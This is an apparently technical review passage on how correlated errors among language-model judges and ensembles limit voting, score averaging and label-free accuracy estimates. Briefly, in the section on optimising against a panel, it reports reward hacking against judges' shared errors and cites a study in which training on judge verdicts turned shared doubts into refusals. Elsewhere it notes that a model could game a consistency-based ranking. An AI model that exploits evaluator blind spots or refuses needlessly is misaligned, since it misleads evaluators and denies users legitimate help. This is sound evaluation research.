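The errors of newer judges overlap even more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench. The three models averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, with an interval of 0.42 to 0.68. The three judges, though from different companies, therefore provided only about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

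Adding three Gemini models and five small open models raised n_eff to 3.83. But the larger panel's vote was right on 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 93.3% for the original three. The small models made different mistakes from the strong ones, and many more of them.

The effective number therefore doesn't predict how accurate a vote will be, but it is more useful for working out how much evidence a set of votes contains. In one test, ten judges compared two sets of responses on 100 questions. An analysis that treated the 1,000 votes as independent found a significant difference in 79% of resampled question sets, but one that counted each question once found one in 52%.

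An average correlation can also hide a fault that only some judges share. To simulate one, Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference answers to a fifth of 2,000 comparisons. They chose the comparisons using the votes of judges that were easily swayed by the order of the responses, so that the majority was wrong on nearly all the reversed ones. The n_eff implied by the votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0, which made the panel look more independent even though its decisions were worse.

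### The limit on any vote

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, argues that the number to measure is the *co-failure rate*, β, the share of questions that every model in the pool gets wrong. A *router* picks one model for each question, and a *cascade* tries a cheap model first and passes doubtful questions to a stronger one. Like a majority vote, both always output an answer that some model in the pool gave. If every model is wrong, all three methods are wrong too, so their accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β.

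The limit also applies to the gain over the best member. If the best member is wrong on 10% of questions and β is 4%, no vote, router or cascade can improve on its accuracy by more than 6 percentage points. A system that generates a new answer from the members' answers could do better, because it isn't restricted to choosing one of them.

Comparing models in pairs cannot determine β. Suppose models A and B each err on half of all questions, independently of each other. The table shows the four equally likely cases, with two possible versions of a third model, C.

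| A | B | C, if it errs when exactly one of A and B does | C, if it errs when both or neither do |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | wrong |
| wrong | right | wrong | right |
| right | wrong | wrong | right |
| wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
| | | **β = 0** | **β = 1/4** |

Both versions of C err on half the questions, and with either one, any two of the three models fail together on a quarter of questions, as they would if their errors were independent. Every pairwise correlation is therefore 0 and n_eff is 3. But all three models fail together on a quarter of questions with one version of C and on none with the other.

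The accuracy of a vote differs as well. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, uses an identity for three models, counting a vote as right when at least two members are right:

accuracy of the vote = 1 − 3*D* + 2*F*.

The double fault of a pair of models is the share of questions that both get wrong. *D* is the average double fault over the three pairs, and *F* is the share of questions that all three models get wrong. The three double faults add up to 3*D*, which counts a question once if exactly two models fail and three times if all three fail. Subtracting 2*F* removes the extra counts and leaves the share of questions on which the vote fails.

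In the example, *D* is 1/4 in both cases, but the vote is right on 25% of questions when β is 0 and on 75% when β is 1/4. The pool with β = 1/4 has the lower ceiling but the better vote, because its joint failures fall on fewer questions. A low β means only that a right answer is usually available, and that answer can still be outvoted.

### How often every model fails

Chen measured β for 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 competition problems from the MATH-500 benchmark. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems (β = 0.052), so no vote among them could have scored above 94.8%. The best single model scored 83.6%.

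A standard statistical model fitted to the average pairwise correlation predicted a β of only 0.021, and a version fitted to every pair separately predicted 0.023. The gap between prediction and result grew with the number of models, from no gap with two models to a factor of about 2.5 with all 67.

A few questions that every model gets wrong would produce this pattern. Suppose every model fails on the same 3% of questions, and each errs independently on 20% of the rest. Two models then both fail on about 7% of questions and ten models all fail on about 3%, but adding more models can never reduce β below 3%.

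The estimate for MATH-500 is uncertain because it depends on just 17 problems, and its 95% interval runs from 0.030 to 0.081. The answer key may be wrong for some of the 17. Chen also left out models designed to reason at length, which might solve some of the problems.

The form of the question makes a large difference to how often every model fails. Of 130 multiple-choice science questions from GPQA Diamond, there were none that all 52 models got wrong. Chen then removed the options and had 18 models write their own answers, which five other models marked. All 18 failed on 10 of the 79 questions with complete results, so β, the share of questions that every model gets wrong, was 0.127. β ranged from 0.038 under the most lenient marking rule to 0.241 under the strictest.

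Part of the increase may come from using fewer models, but guessing is a simple explanation for much of it. If 52 models each guess at random among four options, the chance that all of them miss is about 3 in 10 million. The limit of 100% on a multiple-choice test is therefore weak evidence of what the models know, since nobody can tell a lucky guess from knowledge without the answer key.

A vote can score far below the share of questions that at least one model gets right. In the four-option test of Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but Manrique and colleagues found that a vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%. Routing each question to a single model can also fail to help. When Chen asked GPT-5-mini to pick the most suitable of 15 models for each question, it picked the best overall model every time, so routing gained nothing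 over using that model alone.

### The part of an error that averaging leaves

Many panels give numerical scores instead of votes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show that averaging such scores removes only some of the error. In a simple version of their analysis, judge *j*'s error on a response is

*e*ⱼ = *c* + *u*ⱼ,

where *c* is a common error that affects every judge equally and *u*ⱼ is specific to that judge. If these parts are independent and there are *J* judges, then

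- the variance of the panel's average error is Var(*c*) + Var(*u*)/*J*
- the expected disagreement, measured as the variance of the judges' scores around their average, is Var(*u*) × (*J* − 1)/*J*.

Adding judges reduces the individual part of the error but not the common part. Disagreement among the judges depends only on the individual part, so it gives no information about the common part. The table compares two panels of four judges, each judge with a total error variance of 1.

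| | Mostly individual errors | Mostly common errors |
|---|---|---|
| Var(*c*) | 0 | 0.9 |
| Var(*u*) | 1 | 0.1 |
| Expected disagreement | 0.75 | 0.075 |
| Variance of the panel's average error | 0.25 | 0.925 |

The judges in the right-hand column disagree a tenth as much, but their average is far less reliable. A tester who discarded items with high disagreement would keep such a panel's worst errors.

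Afrin and Shihab also prove that the error judges share cannot be determined from their scores alone. Suppose four judges all give an essay 9 out of 10. The essay may deserve a 9, or it may deserve a 6, with every judge overrating it by 3. The scores are the same either way, so telling the cases apart requires outside evidence or an assumption about how the errors arise.

### Optimising against a panel

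Errors that the judges share do more damage when a system is selected or trained to score well. For example, *best-of-K* generates *K* responses and keeps the one with the highest average score, which may be the response the judges overrate most rather than the best one.

Afrin and Shihab bound this effect for errors whose extremes are no more common than in a normal distribution. Leaving aside any error that is the same for every response, the winning score exceeds the response's true quality by at most

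√(2*v* ln *K*)

on average, where *v* is the variance of the panel's average error if the errors are normal. The expected loss in quality, compared with the best response available, is at most twice this. With 32 responses, the limit on overrating is about 1.3 for the panel with mostly individual errors and 2.5 for the one with mostly common errors. Adding judges can bring the first figure close to 0 but would barely change the second.

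In one experiment, a very small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and five *reward models*, which are trained to score responses, scored them. Choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, although about 37% had at least one correct answer among the 32. This was still 2.8 percentage points better than the average result for a single reward model, with an interval of 0.3 to 5.8. None of five alternatives to a plain average, including more elaborate weightings and the best single reward model, was clearly better.

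Training can strengthen a shared error further, because the system keeps adjusting to whatever the judges reward. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that when a judge's verdicts served as the reward, its slight tendencies could become fixed rules in the trained model. Doubts that the judges shared became refusals, and using a panel instead of a single judge did not prevent this. The best-of-*K* formula may not hold in training at all, because the system can learn to produce responses that the judges assess much less reliably than before.

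### When a panel helps

A vote works best when its members are about equally accurate. Three models with 90% accuracy and independent errors would reach 97.2% by majority vote. But if one model has 90% accuracy and the other two have 70%, the vote reaches only 86.8%, even with independent errors, because the weaker models outvote the best one more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

Kim tested every group of three from pools of 20 to 30 models. The vote beat the group's best member in 10% of groups on MMLU-Pro (a test of general knowledge and reasoning), 5% on TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions) and under 1% on MuSiQue (which requires combining facts from several documents). The best member had a slight advantage because Kim chose it using the same questions. When he chose it on half the questions and tested it on the other half, the shares rose to 16%, 13% and 3%.

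Choosing models for their diversity can make a panel worse. One measure that Kim examined, the share of questions on which at least one of two models is wrong, was almost perfectly correlated with the models' average error rate. A tester who picked the most "diverse" group by this measure would mostly pick weak models. Kim recommends looking for different mistakes only among models of similar accuracy, then comparing the vote with the best single model on new questions.

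The gains under those conditions are modest. On MMLU-Pro, Chen compared votes among different models of similar accuracy with votes among repeated answers from the best of them. With three answers per vote, the mixed group scored 2.7 percentage points higher on average. On MATH-500, where the models' errors were more alike, the advantage was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

Tieman and Markou found a way to choose such groups without labels. They measured how differently models wrote by how much a file-compression program could shrink the models' responses to unrelated prompts when compressing them together. Groups of five models chosen for different writing gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions by majority vote, compared with 12.7 for other groups of similar accuracy. Correct answers rose less, from 71.6 to 72.4, because some questions that would have had a wrong majority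 had no majority instead.

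## Can accuracy be estimated from agreement between models?

A tester can sometimes estimate how accurate several models are by measuring how often they agree. This requires no labels, only an assumption about how much the models' errors overlap. The simplest methods assume that the errors are independent. If the models tend to make the same errors, these methods count some of those errors as correct answers and overestimate accuracy.

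### Three classifiers with independent errors

Suppose two classifiers answer yes-or-no questions with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

*a*₁₂ = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂).

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives

2*a*₁₂ − 1 = (2*p*₁ − 1)(2*p*₂ − 1).

The quantity 2*p* − 1 is 0 for a classifier that guesses and 1 for one that is always right. A single agreement rate can't determine two accuracies, but three classifiers provide three rates for three unknowns. Multiplying the equations for the two pairs that include classifier 1, then dividing by the equation for the other pair, leaves only *p*₁:

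(2*p*₁ − 1)² = (2*a*₁₂ − 1)(2*a*₁₃ − 1) / (2*a*₂₃ − 1).

If all three classifiers have 80% accuracy, each pair agrees on 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of questions, and 2*a* − 1 is 0.36. The formula gives (2*p*₁ − 1)² = 0.36, so 2*p*₁ − 1 is either 0.6 or −0.6, and the accuracy is either 80% or 20%. Both solutions fit because three classifiers that always gave the opposite answers would agree just as often. To rule out 20%, the tester has to assume that the classifiers do better than chance.

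The classifiers can have different accuracies. If the pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of questions, the formula gives (0.48 × 0.32)/0.24 = 0.64 for the first classifier, so its accuracy is 90%. The other two are 80% and 70% accurate.

### How shared errors inflate the estimate

Now suppose all three classifiers fail on the same 10% of questions and err independently on the rest. To keep an overall accuracy of 80%, each must be right on 8/9 of the other questions. When they fail together on a yes-or-no question, they give the same wrong answer, so each pair agrees on

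0.1 + 0.9 × [(8/9)² + (1/9)²] ≈ 82%

of questions. This makes 2*a* − 1 about 0.644. Its square root is about 0.80, so the estimated accuracy is about 90%. The tester would conclude that the classifiers are wrong half as often as they really are.

If the classifiers had been right on those 10% of questions, their outputs would have been the same and their accuracy really would have been 90%. As with the judges' scores in Afrin and Shihab's proof, we can't tell the two cases apart from the outputs alone.

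For three classifiers with the same accuracy *p*, and the same correlation φ between each pair's errors, the agreement rate satisfies

2*a* − 1 = (2*p* − 1)² + 4φ*p*(1 − *p*).

The last term is the part that the basic estimator ignores. The table shows the accuracy it would report.

| Correlation between errors | True accuracy 60% | True accuracy 80% | True accuracy 92% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 80% | 92% |
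| 0.2 | 74% | 85% | 94% |
| 0.4 | 83% | 89% | 95% |
| 0.6 | 89% | 93% | 97% |

The estimate overstates accuracy the most for the weakest classifiers. Three classifiers with 60% accuracy and an error correlation of 0.6 agree as often as three with 80% accuracy and an error correlation of 0.4, so the estimate for both groups is 89%.

Recent language models have correlations in this range. For example, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average accuracy of 92% and an error correlation of 0.56 in Hossain and colleagues' test. If all three had exactly that accuracy and correlation, the estimator would put their error rate at 3.4% instead of 8%.

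Adding a fourth classifier allows a partial check of whether errors are independent, because there are then six agreement rates and only four unknown accuracies. If errors are independent, for example, (2*a*₁₂ − 1)(2*a*₃₄ − 1) must equal (2*a*₁₃ − 1)(2*a*₂₄ − 1). The check can reveal that classifiers 1 and 2 share errors that the others do not. But if all four share errors equally, every rate rises by the same amount and the check still passes.

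### Dawid and Skene's method

The basic estimator can also fail when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose 5% of payments are fraudulent and three classifiers label every payment "honest". They always agree, so their estimated accuracy is 100%, although they miss every fraudulent payment.

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), Dawid and Skene allowed for uneven categories by giving each classifier a separate error rate for each true label. They assumed *conditional independence*, which means that errors are independent among items with the same true label. Their method works as follows:

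1. Guess the label of each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and estimate each classifier's *confusion matrix*, a table of how often it gives each answer for each true label.
3. Use these tables to recalculate the probability of each label for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities as the guesses, until the results stop changing.

If the classifiers detect some frauds, the method can show that they miss others. But if they label every payment "honest", as in the example, the first step does the same and the later steps find no errors.

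The third step gives more weight to classifiers that seem reliable. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, classifier A seems to be right 90% of the time, and B and C each seem to be right 60% of the time. If A outputs "cat" and the other two output "dog", A's answer favours "cat" by 9 to 1, while the other two together favour "dog" by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1. The method chooses "cat", with odds of 4 to 1, whereas a majority vote would choose "dog".

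However, the method estimates a classifier's reliability only from how often it agrees with the others. If B and C often make the same mistakes, the method may treat them as the reliable ones and give A too little weight. This matters in practice because developers now use the method to combine the outputs of language models.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends this method when models often disagree or seem to have individual biases, but notes that the method doesn't measure how hard each item is. As in Eckhardt and Lee's model, hard items can make errors overlap, which violates the independence assumption. GLAD, an alternative, includes a difficulty for each item, but gives each model only one measure of ability and assumes that its errors are symmetric.

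Dawid and Skene's method also has a problem with ratings, because it treats each score, such as 7 out of 10, as a separate category. *AGORA* (2026) shows that if response quality varies continuously, collecting more items cannot reduce the method's error below a certain level.

### The spectral method

Dawid and Skene's procedure can also settle on a solution that is not the best one. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) presents a more direct calculation for yes-or-no questions. It also assumes conditional independence, and that more than half the classifiers do better than chance.

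Their method replaces agreement with covariance. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as −1, the covariance between the outputs of classifiers *i* and *j* is

(1 − *b*²)(2πᵢ − 1)(2πⱼ − 1).

Here π is a classifier's *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracies on "yes" and "no" items, and *b* is the share of "yes" items minus the share of "no" items. This is the basic equation with an extra factor for how common each answer is. In the fraud example, the outputs never vary, so every covariance is 0 and the method provides no evidence that the classifiers do better than chance.

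The covariances form a matrix in which each off-diagonal entry is the product of one number for its row and one for its column. Standard methods from linear algebra can recover these numbers, hence the name *spectral*. The covariance among three classifiers depends on *b* in a different way, so comparing it with the pairwise covariances gives *b* as well. With enough data, quadrupling the number of items roughly halves the error in the estimates.

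Jaffe and colleagues tested the estimate of *b* on simulated classifiers with independent errors. On real data, they instead measured whether weighting a vote by the estimated accuracies improved it. In one test, ten classifiers had to distinguish gamma rays from background in 19,000 recordings. The weighted vote was about 2% more accurate than an earlier spectral method, and both clearly beat a majority vote. This shows the estimates are useful as weights, but not that they are close to the true accuracies. Each classifier had learned from its own random sample of 200 recordings, which probably made their errors less alike than if all ten had used the same sample.

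Two classifiers can be enough if the tester has two groups of items, such as patients from two clinics. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (Slote and Lee, 2024) adapts this approach, the Hui–Walter method, from the evaluation of medical tests. In each group, the tester measures the share of items for which both classifiers output "yes", both output "no", only the first outputs "yes", or only the second does. These four shares add up to 1, so each group provides three independent figures. The six figures from both groups are enough to find six unknowns: two error rates for each classifier and the share of true "yes" items in each group.

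The groups must contain different shares of "yes" items, and each classifier must have the same error rates in both groups. A classifier that does worse on one clinic's patients would violate the second condition. Estimating the six unknowns uses all six figures, so the tester has no data left to check the assumptions.

### Using logical constraints

Known relationships between categories also provide information about accuracy. If one classifier labels a phrase a city and another labels it an animal, at least one is wrong, because nothing is both. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) combines such constraints with agreement between classifiers. It also uses inclusion constraints, such as the rule that every cat is an animal.

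Their program searches for the labels and error rates that best fit the outputs and the constraints. The constraints can also help distinguish 80% accuracy from 20% accuracy, which produce the same agreement. Reversing every label would often violate a constraint, for example by making a phrase both a city and a lake.

The researchers tested the method on about 554,000 noun phrases, using six classifiers from a system that learns facts from the web. The table shows the average difference, in percentage points, between a classifier's estimated and true error rates.

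| | 7 categories | 11 categories |
|---|---|---|
| With logical constraints | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Best method without constraints | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Comparison with the majority vote | 4.0 | 5.1 |

The researchers left Dawid and Skene's method out of that comparison but included it in two tests without constraints. On a smaller set of noun phrases, its error was about 15 times that of comparing each classifier with the majority vote. On brain recordings, its error was about a quarter smaller than the majority vote's. A more elaborate method is therefore not always better, and without labels the tester can't tell which method's estimate is closer to the truth.

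Like metamorphic relations, the constraints can miss consistent errors. If every classifier labels a lake as a city and none labels it as a lake, they violate no constraint.

### Disagreement between two training runs

In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found an even simpler estimate for neural networks. They trained the same network twice on the same photos, changing only a random choice such as the starting weights. The two networks disagreed on about the same share of new photos as each got wrong (its *test error*). The table gives averages for networks trained on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten categories.

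| What differed between the two runs | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training photos | 33.5% | 30.2% |
| Training photos | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Training photos and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |

This is surprising because networks with the same error rate can disagree at very different rates. Suppose two networks are each wrong on 20% of yes-or-no questions. They would never disagree if they made the same errors, disagree on 32% of questions if their errors were independent, and disagree on 40% if they were never wrong together. Disagreement equals the error rate only if each network shares exactly half its errors with the other.

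Jiang and colleagues proved that the two rates are equal, on average over training runs, if the networks as a group are *calibrated*. Suppose we train the network many times and record, for each photo, the share *q* of networks that label it "cat". The group is calibrated if 90% of the photos with *q* = 0.9 are cats, 60% of those with *q* = 0.6 are, and so on for every value of *q* and every category.

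With only two categories, cats and dogs, the proof is short. Take all the photos with the same *q*:

- Two randomly chosen networks disagree if one outputs "cat" and the other "dog". The probability of this is *q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)*q* = 2*q*(1 − *q*).
- By calibration, a share *q* of the photos are cats, and a random network mislabels each of these with probability 1 − *q*. The other 1 − *q* are dogs, which it mislabels with probability *q*. The error rate is therefore also 2*q*(1 − *q*).

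The two rates are equal for every value of *q*, so they are equal overall. If the group is overconfident, the rates differ. For example, if only 60% of the photos with *q* = 0.9 are cats, the networks still disagree on 18% of them, but the error rate is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 42%.

Calibration also requires that when every network labels a photo "cat", the photo is a cat. Calibration therefore rules out errors that all the networks share.

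### Is the argument circular?

Kirsch and Gal (2022) objected in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that a tester needs labels to check whether the networks are calibrated on new data. With those labels, the tester could measure the error rate directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this problem but suggest that calibration may be a safe assumption when the new data resemble the training data.

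Kirsch and Gal tested that suggestion with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration worsened as the test included photos on which the networks disagreed more, even when the photos came from the same collection as the training data. It was worse still on CINIC-10, which adds photos from another source. These are the cases in which a tester would most want to know the networks' error rate.

The objection casts more doubt on the explanation for why disagreement tracks error than on the observation that it does. Kirsch and Gal themselves found that test error rose almost in a straight line with disagreement, a pattern that calibration did not explain. Jiang and colleagues also tested networks on styles of picture they had not been trained on, using photos, art, cartoons and sketches. For networks that had first learned from a large photo collection, disagreement stayed close to the error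 rate except when going from photos to cartoons or sketches, or from sketches to photos. But a tester without labels would not have known which cases were the exceptions.

### Agreement-on-the-line

A *distribution shift* is a change in the kind of data a model receives, such as from clear photos to foggy ones. Testers often have labels for the original data but not the new data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to use the old labels to estimate accuracy on the new data.

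They plotted the accuracy of hundreds of networks on the original data against their accuracy on the new data. After a standard rescaling, written Φ⁻¹, the points often fell close to a straight line. When the researchers plotted agreement between pairs of networks in the same way, those points fell close to nearly the same line. A tester can therefore proceed as follows:

1. Measure how often each pair of networks agrees on the original data and on the new data.
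2. Rescale the rates and fit a line with slope *s* and intercept *t*.
3. Measure each network's accuracy on the original data, using the labels.
4. Estimate its accuracy on the new data from Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = *s* × Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) + *t*.

The next table applies the published lines to a network with 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are later collections of similar photos.

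| | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope and intercept from agreement | 0.857, −0.205 | 0.839, −0.226 |
| Slope and intercept from true accuracy | 0.842, −0.216 | 0.768, −0.287 |
| Estimated accuracy | 81.4% | 80.2% |
| Accuracy on the true line | 80.6% | 75.7% |

The method does not assume that networks make independent errors. If they share errors on the original data, their agreement there is already high, and the line measures how that agreement changes. This is a large advantage over treating agreement itself as the accuracy. On satellite images from new places and times, that simpler approach had an average error of 9.0 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for a refined version of the line method. Baek and colleagues say their error is at most 2 points when the linear relationship holds, but their results show an average error of 3.9 points for CIFAR-10.2.

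Neither accuracy nor agreement followed a clear line on two datasets, one of tissue images from different hospitals and the other of wildlife photos from different cameras. The refined method's average error was about 5 points on each. The tester can detect this problem in advance, because measuring agreement requires no labels. The accuracy and agreement lines also did not match for older kinds of classifier, such as random forests and nearest neighbours, and no proof explains why they match for neural networks.

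### Fine-tuned language models

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found a failure that is harder to notice. The experiments used several versions of one large pretrained model, made by *fine-tuning* it (training it briefly on a particular task). Versions that differed only in the order or selection of the training examples still agreed too often on new data. Their agreement followed a clear line, but that line was too close to the one that would mean no change in agreement between the original and new data. A tester who checked only whether the points formed a line would have trusted an accuracy estimate that was too high.

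Giving the final layer of each version different random starting weights largely fixed this. For versions of CLIP's image classifier fine-tuned this way and tested on distorted photos, the estimates had an average error of 15% of the true accuracy, compared with 37% when only the order of the examples varied. Using different pretrained models also worked on language tasks. With a mixture of GPT, OPT and Llama models, the estimates for questions about Reddit posts were off by about 3.5% of the true score, and those from the next-best method by 9%.

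These are old models, and the researchers had fine-tuned each one for the task. The method did not give reliable estimates for pretrained models that had not been fine-tuned. This is a serious limitation, because people usually give today's language models a new task just by describing it in a prompt.

### Judging single answers and modelling dependence

More recent work on language models often tries to identify which answers are probably wrong instead of estimating overall accuracy. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) has a second model read the first model's answer and uses the second model's output probabilities to score it. On tests of general knowledge, trivia and school mathematics, these scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than the first model's own uncertainty did. Semantic entropy and comparing the two models' own answers worked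 even better, but needed ten to a hundred times as much computing per question.

On the general-knowledge test, the second model did not have to be stronger than the first, which suggests that making different mistakes can matter more than being more capable. But even a ranking that places every wrong answer below every right one does not give an error rate, because the tester still doesn't know where in the ranking the wrong answers begin.

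Other researchers try to estimate the overlap between errors along with the accuracies. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) takes a physics model of how neighbouring magnets align and uses it to represent judges that tend to vote alike because they share a prompt or a weakness. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) describes another method, CARE, which models the judges' biases and correlations without labels.

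Such methods can help when some judges share errors and others do not, because the votes show unusual agreement within one group. Knowing each model's company or architecture is a poor substitute. In Kim and colleagues' regressions, these features and the models' accuracies together explained only 34% to 62% of the variation in how often two models made the same mistake.

Modelling the dependence between judges can't reveal errors that all of them share. To get a single figure for accuracy, the tester must assume how common such errors are or obtain some labels. Without either, the tester can prove only that the error rate lies within a range.

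## What can be proved about errors without any labels?

When answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong. A tester can therefore count contradictions to prove a minimum error rate, without labels and without assuming anything about how far the models' errors overlap. The true rate may be much higher, because many errors cause no contradiction, as when the models agree on a wrong answer.

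### Disagreement between generated programs

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, applied this idea to language models that write code. They had a model write several programs for the same task. The model's *incoherence* on the task is the probability that two of its programs give different outputs for a randomly chosen input. Its *error* is the probability that one of its programs gives a wrong output. Incoherence is at most twice the error, and the proof takes two lines:

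1. If two programs give different outputs for the same input, at least one of them is wrong.
2. Therefore *P*(outputs differ) ≤ *P*(first is wrong) + *P*(second is wrong) = 2 × error.

If pairs of programs differ on 18% of inputs, for example, the model's error is at least 9%. This minimum is close to the true error if the model usually gives the right output. Suppose that on every input it gives the right output 90% of the time and the same wrong output 10% of the time. Two programs then differ with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%, so the proven minimum is 9% and the true error is 10%. If the model instead gives the wrong output 90% of the time, two programs still differ with probability 18% and the proven minimum is still 9%, but the true error is 90%.

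### Faulty programs that agree

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on two sets of short Python tasks, MBPP and HumanEval. Each model wrote ten programs per task, and the researchers ran them on 1,000 generated inputs. They used reference programs to find the tasks on which a model had made errors. On average, incoherence was above zero for 69% of these tasks on MBPP and 66% on HumanEval. On the rest, the programs were wrong but never disagreed on the inputs tested.

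When GPT-4o wrote 50 programs per task instead of ten, the share of faulty tasks with some disagreement rose from 72% to 81% on MBPP and from 70% to 82% on HumanEval. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 increased the share on MBPP more, from 54% to 81%.

The averages conceal large differences between models. The table shows four of the HumanEval results.

| Model | Average error | Faulty tasks with disagreement | Average error on tasks without disagreement |
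|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6.1% | 28% | 5.3% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 6.3% | 30% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 70% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.4% | 92% | 2.6% |

The two Claude models had the lowest error of the 16, but comparing their programs exposed the smallest share of their faulty tasks. Agreement was better evidence of correctness for Llama, the least accurate model, than for the Claude models, probably because Llama's programs agreed only on easy tasks. Higher accuracy doesn't always make faulty tasks harder to detect, since DeepSeek's R1 had an error of only 7.2% and disagreement between its programs exposed 75% of its faulty tasks.

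Valentin and colleagues also ranked the models by how many tasks showed any incoherence. This ranking closely matched the one based on actual errors, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.94. They conclude that incoherence can reliably replace reference programs when comparing models. That may be true of these 16 models, all from 2025 or earlier, but a model trained to write more consistent programs could rise in the ranking without making fewer errors.

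Ambiguous instructions are one source of consistent errors. One MBPP task is to find the largest value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Richter and Papadakis (2026) found in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 always returned the largest number of any kind. The instructions also allowed a second reading, the largest whole number, which the task's tests required.

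Richter and Papadakis tested three models, which settled on a single wrong interpretation in about 11% of MBPP tasks, 3% of HumanEval tasks and 32% of LiveCodeBench tasks. The rate rose to over 50% on versions of the MBPP tasks with deliberately unclear instructions. Some of the resulting programs are wrong only because they don't do what the task's author had in mind. But a user who had the same thing in mind would still get the wrong program, with no disagreement to warn them.

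The proof also assumes that each input has only one correct output. If ambiguous instructions allow two, programs can differ without either being wrong.

Low incoherence does not set an upper limit on the error. If 299 fresh pairs of programs all agree, each on a random input, a tester can be 95% confident that incoherence is no more than 1%. But a model that always writes the same wrong program has an incoherence of zero.

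### Disagreement between two judges

The same proof works for two different models. If two models used as judges disagree on 30% of items, their error rates add up to at least 30%, so at least one is wrong on 15% or more. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) proposes using such limits as an alarm in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*. The tester sets a required accuracy, then checks whether any possible answer key would allow every judge to meet it. If none would, at least one judge falls short, though the tester can't tell which.

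The reasoning is sound, but the paper's example appears to be mistaken. The paper reports that, given two graders' verdicts on 25 comparisons, the graders can't both be more than 50% accurate on every type of verdict. But they could both be that accurate if the correct verdicts were six wins for the first response, 14 wins for the second and five ties.

Corrada-Emmanuel also notes that this kind of logic can never show that judges who agree are correct. Two judges who always agree could both be perfect, so the alarm does not go off. To prove that two agreeing models are wrong, a tester needs a contradiction other than disagreement between them.

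### False agreement

Gorbett and colleagues found one by asking two models about claims that can't both be true. They study *false agreement*, which happens when two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of all false claims, and their errors on these claims have a correlation of ρ, the rate of false agreement is

FA = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

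The first term is the rate if the errors are independent, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. Littlewood and Miller's formula for joint failures of two programs has the same form. The table gives three examples.

| Error rate of each model | Correlation | Rate if independent | Extra from correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36 | 4.0% | 5.8% | 9.8% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 4.0% | 4.2% | 8.2% |
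| 16% | 0.36 | 2.6% | 4.8% | 7.4% |

In this example, lowering the error rate from 20% to 16% reduces false agreement more than lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. Replacing one model with a less similar but weaker one may therefore increase false agreement.

The formula requires labels because the tester must know which claims are false. The models' error rates alone don't determine the rate of false agreement. If one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%, both could accept anywhere from 0% to 5% of them, and would accept 0.5% if their errors were independent.

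### The consistency floor

Gorbett and colleagues get a minimum without labels by pairing each claim with a *complement*, chosen so that exactly one of the two is true. In one pair, the claims are that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one, whichever it is.

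The *consistency floor* is the share of pairs in which both models accept both claims. Each pair contains exactly one false claim, so the floor cannot exceed the rate of false agreement. The table shows how the models can respond to the example, in which "smaller" is true.

| Model 1 accepts | Model 2 accepts | Is there false agreement? | Does it count towards the floor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| both claims | both claims | yes | yes |
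| both claims | only "larger" | yes | no |
| only "larger" | only "larger" | yes | no |
| only "smaller" | only "smaller" | no | no |

In the second row, the tester can prove that model 1 is wrong but not that model 2 is. In the third row, a *shared flip*, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so neither contradicts itself or the other.

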